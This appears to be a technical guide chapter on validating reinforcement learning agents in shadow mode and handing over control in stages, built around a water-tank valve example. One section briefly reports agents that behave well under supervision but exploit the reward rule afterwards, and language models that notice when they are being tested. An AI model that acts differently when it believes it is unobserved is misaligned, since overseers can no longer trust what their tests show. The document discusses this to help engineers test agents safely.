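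Even a good sensor does not correct the reward estimates by itself. Of the 220 flagged minutes, the operator closes the valve in 180 and holds in 40. All 40 holds earn 1, because the pump is healthy and the flag is a false alarm, so ordinary Q-learning would still learn to hold. A clone that picks her most common action would close the valve at every flag and earn 0.83 per minute. Batch-constrained Q-learning with τ at 0.3 would do the same, because when the flag is up she holds only 0.22 times as often as she closes. *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports about 65% more reward in three simulated problems when an agent used a recorded signal related to the hidden factor.

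Engineers can look for misleading inputs by removing inputs one at a time, as Cercola and colleagues did, and measuring how much the proposed actions change. They should also measure the clone's accuracy separately for the steps where the operator changes what she is doing, because the copycat at the traffic light is right 99.8% of the time overall but wrong at the only change.

When no sensor is available, engineers can still calculate how much an unseen factor could matter. Holding earned 1 per minute in the 800 minutes when the operator held. Its reward in the other 200 is unknown, but the reward rule allows anything from −2 to 1 per minute. Always holding would therefore have averaged between 0.4 and 1.0. The operator averaged 0.9, which is within that range, so the log does not justify replacing her with an agent that always holds.

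*Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding* (Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues, 2020) calculates worst-case values for sequences of decisions. To keep the results useful, it concentrates on cases where the hidden factor affects mainly one decision, and it tests the method on simulated sepsis treatment and support for autistic children. *Confounding-Robust Policy Evaluation in Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2020) extends this kind of analysis to systems that run indefinitely. Narrowing the range of possible values usually requires assuming a limit on how strongly the hidden factor influences the operator. At the waterworks, the knocking completely determines the operator's action, so any such limit would make the agent look safer than it is. Before choosing a limit, the engineers should ask the operators how often they act on something not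 shown on the screen.

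## Testing an agent that has never acted

Sensors, interviews and worst-case limits reduce the problem of hidden information, but the engineers still have to decide whether to trust the agent with the valve. This is hard because a background agent has no results of its own. The log records only what the operator's actions led to, so it shows the result of the agent's proposed action only when the operator took the same one. The engineers therefore have the least evidence about the steps where handing over control would change the action taken.

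The agent also has to stay the same during a test. Engineers stop one copy from learning and run it on shifts it did not learn from, so this stage is shadow testing in the strict sense. Another copy can keep learning in the meantime.

### What the agreement rate shows and hides

The simplest score is the share of steps at which the agent proposes the action the operator took. Suppose the waterworks tests four policies on 50 recorded runs of 20 steps each, all by the operator who holds at the first two high readings and closes the valve at the third. Twenty runs begin at high and 30 at low. Of the 1,000 steps, 910 are at normal, 30 at low and 60 at high. At high, she holds 40 times and closes the valve 20 times.

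| Policy under test | Agreement | What it would do with a high tank |
|---|---|---|
| Correct at low and normal, holds at high | 98% | Leave it high for ever |
| Best possible policy | 96% | Close at once |
| Always holds | 95% | Leave it high for ever |
| Correct at low and normal, opens at high | 94% | Cause an overflow |

The policy with the highest agreement never brings the level down, and the one that floods the room scores only two points lower. Most steps are quiet, so a mistake in a rare state hardly lowers the average agreement.

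An agent's agreement with the human operator shows whether it has learned anything about the job. In *Development of a Reinforcement Learning Algorithm to Optimize Corticosteroid Therapy*, a study of 3,051 intensive care admissions in Amsterdam, the agent chose among five actions. Its agreement with the doctors started at 22%, about what chance would give, and reached 63% after training. We can't tell from this figure whether the agent's choices in the other 37% of cases were improvements or mistakes.

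An agent's score is easier to interpret when we know how closely skilled people agree with each other. *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) compared an insulin-dosing agent with 15 doctors on 226 doses, using an expert panel's doses as the reference. The agent's average error was 1.18 units, compared with 1.46 for junior doctors, 1.27 for intermediate doctors and 0.95 for senior doctors. About 81% of the agent's doses changed in the same direction as the panel's and came within 20% of them. For a continuous quantity, engineers have to choose such a tolerance before the test, because any agent will agree with the reference if the tolerance is wide enough.

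The rate should also be calculated separately for each level of danger. *Learning Dynamic Representations and Policies from Multimodal Clinical Time-Series with Informative Missingness* (2026), which proposes a shadow-mode protocol for treatment policies, found that agreement with doctors was lower in severe cases, where a policy can differ from them the most, than in mild ones.

#### A misleading comparison of outcomes

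It is tempting to then compare the results of steps where the operator and agent agreed with the results where they disagreed. The AI Clinician, a reinforcement learning system that suggests doses for sepsis (organ failure caused by severe infection), became known partly for such a comparison. Survival was highest among patients whose doses were closest to its suggestions and fell as the difference grew, according to *Learning dynamic treatment strategies for coronary heart diseases by artificial intelligence*. Wang and colleagues found the same pattern with insulin.

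Patients can survive more often when their doctors agree with the agent, even if the agent's advice makes no difference. Suppose the dose has no effect on survival in a ward with 800 mild cases, of whom 95% survive, and 200 severe cases, of whom 60% survive. The doctors agree with the agent in 90% of the mild cases and 40% of the severe ones. Of the 800 patients whose doctors agree with the agent, 732 survive, or 91.5%. Of the 200 whose doctors disagree, 148 survive, or 74%. The gap arises only because doctors disagree with the agent more often about sicker patients.

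### Reviewing disagreements blind

People who know the work can judge some of what the log leaves open. Their review is most useful if it concentrates on dangerous disagreements and if the reviewers do not know which action was the agent's. One workable procedure has eight steps:

1. Before the test, operators and engineers write down the hazards and grade them. At the waterworks, an overflow might be grade 3, a long spell outside the normal level grade 2 and needless valve wear grade 1.
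2. A program gives each disagreement the grade of the worst result that either action could plausibly have had.
3. The engineers select every grade 3 case, a random sample of the others and a few steps where both sides agreed, since both can be wrong.
4. Each reviewer sees the readings up to the moment of decision, without the outcome, and states what they would do.
5. The reviewer then sees the two actions in random order, without labels, and marks each as acceptable, poor or dangerous.
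6. A second reviewer repeats the work separately, and a third settles differences. Some cases come back two weeks later to test consistency.
7. The engineers reveal the sources and calculate the results for each grade.
8. Finally, the original operator sees the disputed cases and explains what she noticed at the time.

The outcome stays hidden until the end because people judge a decision more harshly once they know it turned out badly. Showing it earlier would also favour the operator, since only her action has an outcome.

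Results from a graded sample need reweighting. Suppose the log has 2,000 disagreements, of which 100 are grade 3. Reviewers check all 100 and mark two proposals as dangerous. They also check one in ten of the other 1,900 and mark one as dangerous. That one counts as ten, so the estimate is 12 dangerous proposals in 2,000, or 0.6%.

Medical researchers have tried most of these steps. Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, defined four clinical hazards for the AI Clinician, which provide the groundwork for a grading scheme. *Artificial intelligence-based diagnostic decision support for primary care of older adults* describes a review in which ten clinicians each read 80 patient visits. For each visit, they saw diagnoses and orders from either one of two models or the treating clinician. They weren't told which, and they marked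 what they disagreed with and what was missing. Including the real decisions gives a baseline, because reviewers object to some of their colleagues' choices too. Wang and colleagues had three experts choose between the agent's insulin plan and the treating doctor's. The experts preferred the agent's plan in 64.2% of comparisons, and in 65.8% when they repeated the review.

Blinding fails if the agent has a recognisable style, such as giving valve settings to three decimal places. Reviewers should therefore also guess which action came from the agent. *Evaluating AI-based comprehensive clinical decision support for sepsis and ARDS*, a protocol for testing advice on patients who need ventilators, uses this guess as its main measurement. But advice that reviewers can't distinguish from a doctor's may still be no better.

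Random sampling can miss the most unusual proposals. In *Trajectory Inspection*, Ji, Oberst and colleagues (2020) looked for cases where a sepsis policy recommended unexpectedly aggressive treatment or where the predicted outcome was surprisingly good. Clinicians then compared each patient's predicted course with the real one. This review showed that the model was biased towards predicting discharge, even for patients still on drugs to support their blood pressure. It also showed that the policy tended to recommend high doses of those drugs, possibly because the data contained few examples. This is another case of extrapolation error, and clinicians could see it by reading the charts.

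### Estimating the agent's reward from the operator's log

*Off-policy evaluation* uses data from one policy to estimate how much reward another would earn. It has three common forms.

#### Importance weights

The first form gives more weight to logs that resemble what the agent would have done. If log i has total discounted reward Gᵢ, the operator's policy is μ and the agent's is π, the estimate from n logs of T steps is

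$$\hat V=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}w_i\,G_i,\qquad w_i=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\frac{\pi(a_t\mid s_t)}{\mu(a_t\mid s_t)}$$

If the agent always chooses the same action in a given state, the numerator of each fraction is 1 when the operator took that action and 0 otherwise. A single mismatch therefore gives the whole log a weight of 0.

Suppose the operator picks the agent's action 80% of the time at every step. The chance that a 20-step log matches throughout is

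$$0.8^{20}\approx 0.0115$$

or about 1.2%. Out of 10,000 logs, about 115 count, each with a weight of about 87, and the other 9,885 contribute nothing. If the agent would cause an overflow in one run out of 200, the 115 matching logs would more likely than not contain no overflow at all. With 40-step logs, only one or two of the 10,000 would match. At 98% agreement, two-thirds of the 20-step logs would count, so the method is most precise for an agent that would change almost nothing.

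Engineers also have to estimate the operator's probabilities, usually with a clone. If the clone estimates the 80% probability as 85%, the weight for a matching log falls from 87 to 26. *Weighted importance sampling* divides by the sum of the weights instead of by n. This cancels an error that is the same in every log and makes the estimate steadier, but adds some bias.

Weighting the logs cannot show the result of an action that the operator never takes. For example, one policy opens the valve when the level is high, which the operator never did. Every log in which the level reached high therefore has a weight of 0. The weighted average uses only the logs in which the level stayed low or normal, so the policy looks perfect even though it floods the room.

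#### Fitted Q-evaluation

*Fitted Q-evaluation* uses all the records, including those from logs that match only in part. It trains a network towards the target

$$y=r+\gamma\,Q(s',\pi(s'))$$

This is the Q-learning target, but with the agent's own next action in place of the one with the highest estimated value. It estimates the value of the agent's policy without the long product of fractions.

The estimate can still have the extrapolation error that made the agent hard to train. The log contains no overflow, so the estimate for the policy that opens at high could be 14 instead of −10. Training a separate evaluation network on separate shifts is good practice, but it does not remove this error, because those shifts contain no overflow either.

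*FSPO* (Hu, Hu et al., 2026) describes a related problem with a controller that adjusts the training of language models. A risk estimate learned from one controller's behaviour did not fit another's, and a score that was accurate over all logged actions could be wrong for the actions that a reward maximiser picked. When the two controllers differed greatly, calculating the risk for the controller that would be in charge cut the error on the chosen actions from 0.108 to 0.053.

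The intervals around such estimates can be misleadingly narrow. In *Learning Dynamic Representations and Policies from Multimodal Clinical Time-Series with Informative Missingness*, fitted Q-evaluation gave a sepsis policy a score of 0.679, 28.6% above the clinicians' score, with an interval from 0.673 to 0.686. That interval accounts for chance in the choice of patients, but not for errors in the estimated values of treatments that doctors seldom gave. The policy's advantage fell to 25.9% when it was tested on later years than the training data.

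#### Doubly robust estimates

A *doubly robust* estimate starts from the network's prediction and uses the weights to correct it. For a single decision in state s it is

$$\hat V_{DR}=\hat Q(s,\pi(s))+\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}w_i\,\big(r_i-\hat Q(s,a_i)\big)$$

In an example with ten high readings, counting only the immediate reward, the operator closed the valve eight times, earning 1 each time, and held twice, earning 0. The agent would close the valve, but the network wrongly predicts that closing earns 0.6. Each of the eight records where the operator closed the valve has a weight of 1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25, so the estimate is 0.6 + (8 × 1.25 × 0.4) ÷ 10 = 1, which is correct. If the network were right and the weights wrong, there would be no error to correct and the estimate would again be 1. The method is called doubly robust because it needs only one of the two to be right. If both are wrong,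 for example if the network predicts 0.6 and the weights are 2, the estimate is 1.24, which is more than any single step can earn.

Over a sequence, the correction applies at every step, so the weights multiply again and long runs remain a problem. *Leveraging transformer-based artificial intelligence for enhanced anesthetic decision-making in orthopedic surgery* scored its dosing policy with both weighted importance sampling and a doubly robust estimate, and the policy scored higher than the doctors on both. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because both estimates use the same records and would share any bias from information missing from them. In the example of the pump that only the operator could hear, all three methods would estimate that constant holding earns 1.0 per minute, when it would earn 0.4.

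#### How far these estimates go in practice

Many published treatment policies have been evaluated only on past records. *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* (2026) lists examples from studies of sepsis, sedation and breast cancer screening. Lee, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Loop Diuretic Treatment for Mortality Reduction in Patients With Acute Dyspnea*, warn that the lack of a standard procedure has often led to overfitted policies and inaccurate evaluations.

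OVISS, one of the larger studies, examined when to start vasopressin, a drug that raises blood pressure, after the onset of septic shock in more than 14,000 patients. According to *ABC'S of AI*, it projected that following the agent would lower the odds of death to 0.81 of their actual level. The same article explains the *E-value*, which measures how strongly an unrecorded factor would have to be associated with both the treatment and the outcome to explain away a result. With an E-value of 1.46, a risk ratio of 1.46 for each association would be enough. How ill a patient looks to an experienced nurse could plausibly be associated that strongly with both.

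Engineers should estimate harm separately from reward, because a high average reward can hide a rare overflow. *A Unified Benchmark for Dynamic Medical Treatment Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that effectiveness and safety do not always improve together.

### Why silent hours are not failure-free trials

The limit of 3 in 200 given earlier for shifts without an overflow comes from a simple rule. If each of n independent trials fails with probability p, the chance of seeing no failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives

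$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 300 trials without a failure, the true rate is below about 1% with 95% confidence. Showing that it is below one in a thousand takes 3,000.

This does not apply to 3,000 hours without an overflow if the agent took no actions during them. The agent could not have caused an overflow, so the record reflects only the operator's control. Consecutive hours are also not independent if the same person works through the same quiet night.

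The rule does apply to events in which the agent could have failed. If engineers pick 300 separate occasions on which the level was high, and the agent never proposes *open*, then it would propose *open* on fewer than about 1% of such occasions. This bound applies only to single proposals in situations that arise under the operator's control, not to situations that the agent's own earlier actions would create.

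### Recorded scores and real driving

Driving research shows most clearly how far a program's score on recorded data can differ from its performance in control. Researchers call a test on recorded data *open-loop*, because the program's output does not affect what it sees next, and a test with the program in control *closed-loop*. *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models* (Codevilla et al., 2018) measured how well various networks predicted recorded driving, then let them drive in a simulator. Two networks with the same prediction error could drive very differently. Open-loop scores matched driving performance better when the researchers chose the test recordings and error measure carefully, so these scores can still be useful.

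*Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (Dauner et al., 2023) found that scoring planners on how closely they match a human driver can rank them in the opposite order from scoring them on how well they control the car. On nuPlan, a benchmark built from recorded city driving, a simple network that used the lane's centre line and the car's past motion scored 86 out of 100 for matching the driver, but only about 50 when it controlled the car. A planner that followed fixed rules and tried out several paths in a short internal simulation scored 42 for matching the driver and about 93 when it controlled the car.

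Newer benchmarks are designed to test recovery from mistakes while keeping the convenience of recordings. *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (Cao and co-authors, 2025) generates artificial views from positions near the recorded path and gives the most weight to positions that the tested planner would probably reach. Pomerleau used similarly shifted camera images for training rather than testing. The benchmark's scores accounted for about 80% of the variation in closed-loop results, compared with 70% for the best earlier open-loop score. Open-loop and closed-loop results still differ for large models too. The driving model that Cercola and colleagues examined, described earlier, seldom planned a path into an obstacle in recorded scenes but often did so in simulated ones.

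### Simulators and digital twins

A simulator shows what happens when the agent acts, without harming anything. A *digital twin* is a simulator that engineers fit to a particular system and keep updating with data from it. Simulating the tank takes only a few lines of code, but realistic twins are large projects. *A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace* (2026) describes one that combines radar data, flight plans, weather and a learned model of aircraft performance. The twin comes from Project Bluebird, a partnership of the air traffic company NATS, the Alan Turing Institute and the University of Exeter.

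Bluebird's agents take an adapted version of the assessment that NATS gives its trainee controllers. According to *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (2026), the trainees' course follows the requirements of Britain's Civil Aviation Authority but teaches only the fundamentals, so passing it would not qualify a trainee or an agent for a working sector.

Tests of an agent in a twin are only as reliable as the twin is accurate. Engineers can replay the operator's recorded actions in the twin and compare the simulated levels with the real ones, but this checks its accuracy only for actions the operator took. If the agent opened the valve when the tank's level was already high, a twin built from the laws of flow would show the tank overflowing, while one that learned from the log alone might show the level rising without limit. The patient model that Wang and colleagues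 used to train their insulin agent was off by an average of 2.13 millimoles of glucose per litre in new patients from the same source, about a third of the width of the target range of 3.9 to 10. Tests in such a model can reveal a bad policy, but the model is too inaccurate to show that a policy never lets a patient's glucose fall too low.

### Silent trials in hospitals

The AI Clinician shows how long it can take to get from learning on patient records to treating patients. The system divides each patient's stay into four-hour blocks, assigns each block to one of 750 states and suggests doses of intravenous fluid and of a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure by narrowing the vessels. Its training data covered 17,083 intensive care patients, according to *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*. Imperial College London's *AI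 doctor could boost chance of survival for sepsis patients* reported that the system matched or improved on the doctors' decisions 98% of the time in past records, but it had not treated any patients.

A small test with doctors gave less favorable results. Li, Albert-Smet and Faisal (2020), in *Optimizing Medical Treatment for Sepsis in Intensive Care*, showed three intensive care consultants the histories of ten patients and asked each for a dose and a measure of uncertainty. The researchers then checked whether three other doses fell within each consultant's range: the one in the patient's record, the one from the AI Clinician and one from a newer policy of their own.

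| | Recorded dose | AI Clinician | Newer policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vasopressor: average share of consultants who could have chosen it | 70% | 47% | 64% |
| Vasopressor: outside all three ranges | 3% | 23% | 3% |
| Fluid: average share of consultants who could have chosen it | 58% | 62% | 64% |
| Fluid: outside all three ranges | 13% | 10% | 3% |

Nearly a quarter of the AI Clinician's vasopressor doses were ones that none of the three consultants would have considered. Three consultants and ten patients are too few for a firm conclusion, but the test was quick and identified the drug that needed attention. None of the consultants would have considered 13% of the recorded fluid doses either. Li and colleagues suggest that in such cases something may have happened that the data did not include. They call the method "shadow mode", although it used old records rather than live patients.

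The next study did use current data. The Health Research Authority's *AI Clinician XP1* describes a trial in two NHS trusts in which the doctors on duty did not receive the system's recommendations. Instead, off-duty intensive care doctors reviewed batches of patient data with the names replaced by codes, according to Imperial College London's *AI Clinician XP2*. This kept the advice from affecting treatment and let the researchers check that their software worked with live hospital records. But an off-duty doctor who reads the same data as the agent cannot notice what the data leave out. The follow-up, XP2, is planned to run the system at the bedside in four units, with an estimated 64 participants. Its registry entry still says it is not yet enrolling, and neither study's entry gives results.

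*Clinical decision support in hematological malignancies using a case-grounded AI agent* reports a completed silent trial of HemaGuide, an AI agent that recommends treatment for blood cancers but does not use reinforcement learning on patient outcomes. For a month, HemaGuide processed each case the day before it went to a hospital's tumour board, the group of specialists who decide on treatment. The board decided without seeing the agent's advice. Of 92 consecutive cases, 64 met the criteria for inclusion, and the agent's recommendation agreed with the board's decision in 53 of these (82.8%). After correcting for chance, the agreement score was 0.795 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

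With 64 cases, the true agreement rate could be anywhere from about 72% to 90%. A system in service would also have to recognise cases like the 28 excluded ones and leave them alone. The trial compared decisions and not the patients' later health, so the 11 disagreements could be errors by either side.

Running a model without alerting anyone can raise an ethical problem. *Transforming sepsis management* notes that it complicates informed consent, because the model may produce information that doctors could have acted on. The trial's rules should specify in advance whether an independent person watches for urgent warnings. Any shift in which that person intervenes must be excluded from the comparison.

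### Trials beside air traffic controllers

Control rooms used silent trials before they used learning agents. *GreAT Experiments* (2023) describes a test of MergeStrip 3.0, a tool that helps air traffic controllers put arriving aircraft in order. From 31 March to 13 April 2023, an extra controller used it in a working operations room while the two controllers on duty handled the traffic. Eleven controllers took part, in sessions that covered three periods of the day and lasted four and a half hours daily, or 63 hours in all. They reported that automatic detection of arrivals was a great help in heavy traffic and that one distance reading seemed more accurate than in the current version. Such comments show whether a tool is usable, but no aircraft flew the sequences it suggested, so any fuel saving had to be calculated.

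A larger European project tested ground systems that receive an aircraft's own prediction of its path. By the end of September 2020, its shadow systems had processed about 20,000 flights, and controllers at Maastricht had used the data for a further 11,000 in "pre-operational mode", according to CORDIS, the European Union's research database. Some of these flights took place in unusually empty skies, because the pandemic had almost eliminated traffic that spring. Totals of flights or hours should therefore be broken down by how busy the controllers were.

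Neither trial involved an agent that could take over the job, but Project Bluebird is closer to that. *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity* (2026) states its aim of running the world's first live shadow trial of a sector of airspace, and Aerospace America describes a plan to feed an AI agent real-time traffic information in 2026.

### Agents that recognise a test

All these tests assume that an agent proposes the same actions in the background as it would take in control. A valve controller with nine table entries cannot do otherwise, but a more capable agent might. Langlois and Everitt's evolution strategy, described earlier, behaved well while a supervisor checked it and exploited the reward rule afterwards. A background agent that receives the executed actions has an easy clue that it is not in control, because its own proposals never take effect. Evidence from 2026 makes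 this a practical concern for large language models. In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, the UK AI Security Institute reported replaying a scenario in which one model had misbehaved. Newer models misbehaved less but also said more often that they were being tested, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement would last in real use. Engineers can remove obvious clues and keep the inputs identical before and after handover, but good behaviour in the background remains weaker evidence for an agent that can tell whether it is in control.

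### What regulators accept, and when to leave the silent stage

Regulators and hospital boards mostly treat silent running as a step towards a decision. Because the software did not affect care, the National Health Service (NHS) chest X-ray project could start as a service evaluation, which needs less approval than a clinical trial. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* explains that the findings then went into a safety case under DCB0160, the NHS standard for managing the clinical risks of new software. In the United States, *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research‐Part 4* says that silent studies typically qualify for a faster ethics review, though the review board must still decide whether the software counts as a medical device. Before the software leaves the silent stage, the researchers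 have to assess bias across groups of patients and document tests with deliberately difficult inputs.

None of this shows that patients do better. *AI as an intervention* recommends silent trials and off-policy evaluation as preparation for a randomised trial, which does measure benefit. Actual requirements are often lower. *Transforming sepsis management* reports that fewer than 10% of the AI devices approved by the US Food and Drug Administration are supported by prospective trials. Adelaide University reports that the leader of the project behind the 2026 review of silent trials wants such trials to be mandatory. California does not count Tesla's silent comparisons for self-driving cars as road testing.

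The waterworks therefore has to set its own conditions, and it should write them down before the test begins, while nobody knows which ones the agent will fail. They would justify only a limited live trial with the operator at the valve. The numbers below suit a small tank, and a system that can kill people would need stricter ones:

1. The agent has not changed since the test began, and its training data includes none of the test shifts.
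2. The test log includes every operator, both busy and quiet periods, and at least 300 separate occasions on which the level was high. Recovery drills can supply some of these.
3. On those 300 occasions the agent never proposed *open*, which puts the rate below about 1%.
4. Blinded reviewers found no dangerous proposal among the grade 3 disagreements, and in the other grades they rated the agent's actions no worse than the operator's.
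5. The engineers have asked the operators about every grade 3 disagreement, and no explanation depends on something the agent cannot observe.
6. Any claim that the agent would earn more than the operator rests on at least 100 logs that match its choices throughout, and a second method of estimation supports it.
7. In a simulator that reproduces shifts the engineers did not use to build it, the agent completed 3,000 runs from varied starting levels without an overflow.
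8. When an engineer froze the gauge, cut the signal or fed in an impossible reading, the agent stopped proposing actions and raised an alarm.
9. Someone who did not build the agent has checked the results and has the authority to refuse.

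## Handing over control in stages

Once the agent meets the nine conditions, engineers can enlarge its role step by step, so that each new kind of mistake appears while its consequences are still small. Every stage needs an entry test and a way back. A plan for the waterworks might look like this:

| Stage | What the agent does | Entry test | What sends it back a stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent | Learns, or logs proposals that the operator cannot see | The checks on the data path | Nothing: the engineers stop and repair it |
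| Advisory | Shows its proposals while the operator works the valve | The nine conditions | Operators accept planted bad proposals in a simulator, or advised shifts go worse than others |
| Limited control | Works the valve at low and normal, and later at high, while the operator watches | Operators reject the planted proposals, and advised shifts go no worse | A dangerous action, or four takeovers in 100 runs |
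| Wider control | Works the valve at all levels with the operator on call | 3,000 high readings handled in control without a dangerous action | The same events, or any change to the plant or the program |

The agent should first take control at the low and normal levels, where the operator can correct a wrong move at the next step. Smart and Kaelbling's robot drove slightly worse just after it took control, which is another reason to keep the agent away from the high level at first. Before the agent acts at the high level, engineers should fit an automatic cut-out that shuts the inlet if the valve opens when the level is high.

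The version in control should stay fixed while a second copy keeps learning, as in the silent tests. The copy's data now includes the agent's own actions, and each new version starts again at the silent stage.

Unlike silent hours, hours in control count as trials of the agent, but takeovers complicate the count. If the operator steps in before every overflow, the record contains no overflows and engineers learn little about the agent from it. They should count a takeover as a failure unless a reviewer concludes that the agent would have recovered. Collecting enough trials also takes a long time. If the level reaches high twice a shift, 3,000 of these trials take 1,500 shifts, or about 500 days of round-the-clock operation.

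Returning control to the operator should be easier than promoting the agent to the next stage. Anyone on shift should be able to return the valve to the operator with one switch, while promotion needs the same independent approval as the first live trial. The switch should also close the valve, because an open valve could fill the tank before the operator has read the gauge. A limit on the number of takeovers helps detect a gradual decline in performance. If the agent averaged one takeover per 100 runs when it entered the stage and that rate hasn't changed, there is only about a 2% chance of four or more in the next 100.

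### Letting the program decide who acts

The simplest rule for dividing control is a fixed list of situations, as in the plan above. Gassert and Althoff instead had the program choose at every step whether to execute the agent's action or the baseline's, and they tested two rules for choosing.

In the first rule, the agent produces an extra number d between 0 and 1 along with its action. The program executes the agent's action if d is above a threshold η:

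$$a^{\text{executed}}=\begin{cases}a^{\text{agent}} & \text{if } d>\eta\\ a^{\text{baseline}} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Ordinary reinforcement learning trains both outputs, so the agent can learn when to leave control to the baseline. Gassert and Althoff also tried subtracting a penalty of λ‖a^agent − a^baseline‖ from the reward, which encourages the agent to propose actions close to the baseline's.

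The second rule compares the estimated values of the two actions:

$$a^{\text{executed}}=\begin{cases}a^{\text{agent}} & \text{if } Q(s,a^{\text{agent}})>Q(s,a^{\text{baseline}})\\ a^{\text{baseline}} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Under both rules, the replay buffer stores the executed action. Each training run begins with a random number of baseline steps, so the agent soon encounters states close to success.

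The test simulates a point moving in a square of 10 by 10 units. The point starts in the left half and has to reach a target in the right half within 100 steps. 95% of runs also include an obstacle, a straight line that the point cannot cross. The baseline is a simple program that always moves the point directly toward the target. This is the best policy when nothing is in the way, but the point gets stuck whenever the obstacle blocks its path.

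With the sparse reward, the agent earns 500 for reaching the target and loses 1 at every other step. The dense reward adds points for moving closer and subtracts 2 for a collision. Gassert and Althoff trained each version with five random seeds:

| Who decides | Reward | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Agent always acts | Sparse | Learns nothing useful |
| Agent always acts | Dense | Approaches the target but fails to reach it precisely |
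| Agent's extra output, no penalty | Sparse | Collapses to the baseline |
| Agent's extra output, no penalty | Dense | Clearly beats the baseline |
| Agent's extra output, with penalty | Sparse | Learns successfully, even with a very small target |
| Comparison of Q-values | Sparse | Learns successfully, but does slightly less well than the extra output |

In the third row, the agent learned to collect the reward by leaving everything to the baseline, so it did not explore ways around the obstacle. The penalty prevented this. Even in successful versions, the baseline acted in more than 90% of steps. In the example Gassert and Althoff map, the agent mainly took over behind the obstacle and returned control once the way was clear. Because it had learned only this detour, the finished system still needed the baseline for everything else.

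Gassert and Althoff conclude that their algorithm "can readily be deployed on a wide variety of systems". But they did not test it with a human operator or on a physical system, and a collision in their simulation only left the point where it was. Under the second rule, a human operator serving as the baseline would also have to keep working the valve even when her actions were not controlling it, because the comparison requires her action at every step.

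### Why comparing Q-values can flood the tank

When the tank level is high, the neural network described earlier wrongly values opening the valve at 14 and closing it at 10. The operator closes the valve, but the agent proposes opening it. Since 14 is greater than 10, the second rule gives the agent control, and the tank overflows.

At normal, the same error makes opening the valve look better than holding, so the rule takes control from the operator there too. At low, the agent and the operator would both open the valve, so the rule changes nothing.

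This result follows from comparing a learner with a skilled operator. If she takes the best action, no other action is worth more, so the agent's proposal can look better only if the estimates are wrong. The rule then transfers control exactly where the errors are large enough to reverse the ranking. With a weaker operator, some transfers are improvements. For example, if she holds at high, correct estimates give 10 for closing and 9 for holding, so the agent should take over.

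In the simulation, letting the agent act corrected such errors without physical damage. The rule used more of the agent's actions early in training, which Gassert and Althoff attribute to the network's random starting values. At the waterworks, correcting the errors this way would cause a flood.

An uncertainty margin makes the rule stricter. Engineers can train several networks and calculate, for each one, how much more it values the agent's action than the operator's. If D̄ is the average of these differences and σ is their standard deviation, the agent acts only when

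$$\bar D-k\sigma>0$$

With k = 2, the margin gives these results at the high level:

| Comparison | Average difference | Standard deviation | Margin | Who acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening against closing, networks disagree | 4 | 3 | −2 | Operator, correctly |
| Opening against closing, networks make similar errors | 4 | 1 | 2 | Agent, and the tank overflows |
| Closing against holding, few records | 1 | 0.6 | −0.2 | Operator, who wrongly holds |
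| Closing against holding, more records | 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 | Agent, correctly |

The margin blocks a bad transfer only when the networks disagree, and it also delays some good ones. An automatic cut-out at high protects the tank in the first two cases because it does not use the estimates.

An agent's uncertainty can also be a poor guide to danger. *Policy Optimization Under Imperfect Human Interactions with Agent-Gated Shared Autonomy* (Xue, An and Yan) gives an example from a driving simulator. A car was pointing in a dangerous direction, but an uncertainty-based method rated the need for human help as low. The paper explains that a dangerous area no longer looks uncertain once the agent has visited it a few times. A second method, which learned to predict when people would intervene, asked for help at a safe moment, probably because people tend to intervene too early near a hazard.

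### Asking the operator when models of her disagree

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, use no value estimates. Their program imitates a person and asks her to act when plausible explanations of her behaviour predict different actions. They prove a limit on how much more likely the program can make an accident that she would rarely cause.

The program starts with a list of possible models of the operator. Each model π gives a probability for every action after any history h of observations and actions, and each has a starting weight w(π). When the operator acts, the program updates the weights:

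$$w(\pi\mid h)\;\propto\; w(\pi)\prod_{k\,:\,\text{operator acted}}\pi(a_k\mid h_k)$$

Models that predicted the operator's actions well gain weight. Steps where the imitator acted do not affect the weights, so the imitator cannot become more confident in a model by observing its own actions.

The program then ranks the models by weight. It keeps a model if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of that model and all those ranked above it. For each action, the program uses the lowest probability that any of the remaining models gives, and it asks the operator with whatever probability is left over:

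$$p(a)=\min_{\pi\,\in\,\text{kept models}}\pi(a\mid h),\qquad p(\text{ask})=1-\sum_a p(a)$$

For a high tank at the waterworks, the program might have two models left:

| | Close | Hold | Open | Ask the operator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 95% | 5% | 0% | |
| Model B | 60% | 40% | 0% | |
| Imitator | 60% | 5% | 0% | 35% |

The imitator never opens the valve at high readings, because at least one plausible model assigns that action zero probability. If the two models began with equal weights and α is 0.001, then 16 closures in a row by the operator would eliminate model B. The imitator would then follow model A and stop querying the operator about high readings.

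Cohen and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the requests become rare and the imitator's behaviour approaches the operator's. They also prove an upper limit on the probability of any event that would have been unlikely with the operator in control throughout. The limit applies from the first step, when the imitator knows nothing about the operator. Unlike earlier guarantees, this one doesn't require the system to restart after each run. It also makes no assumptions about how the system works.

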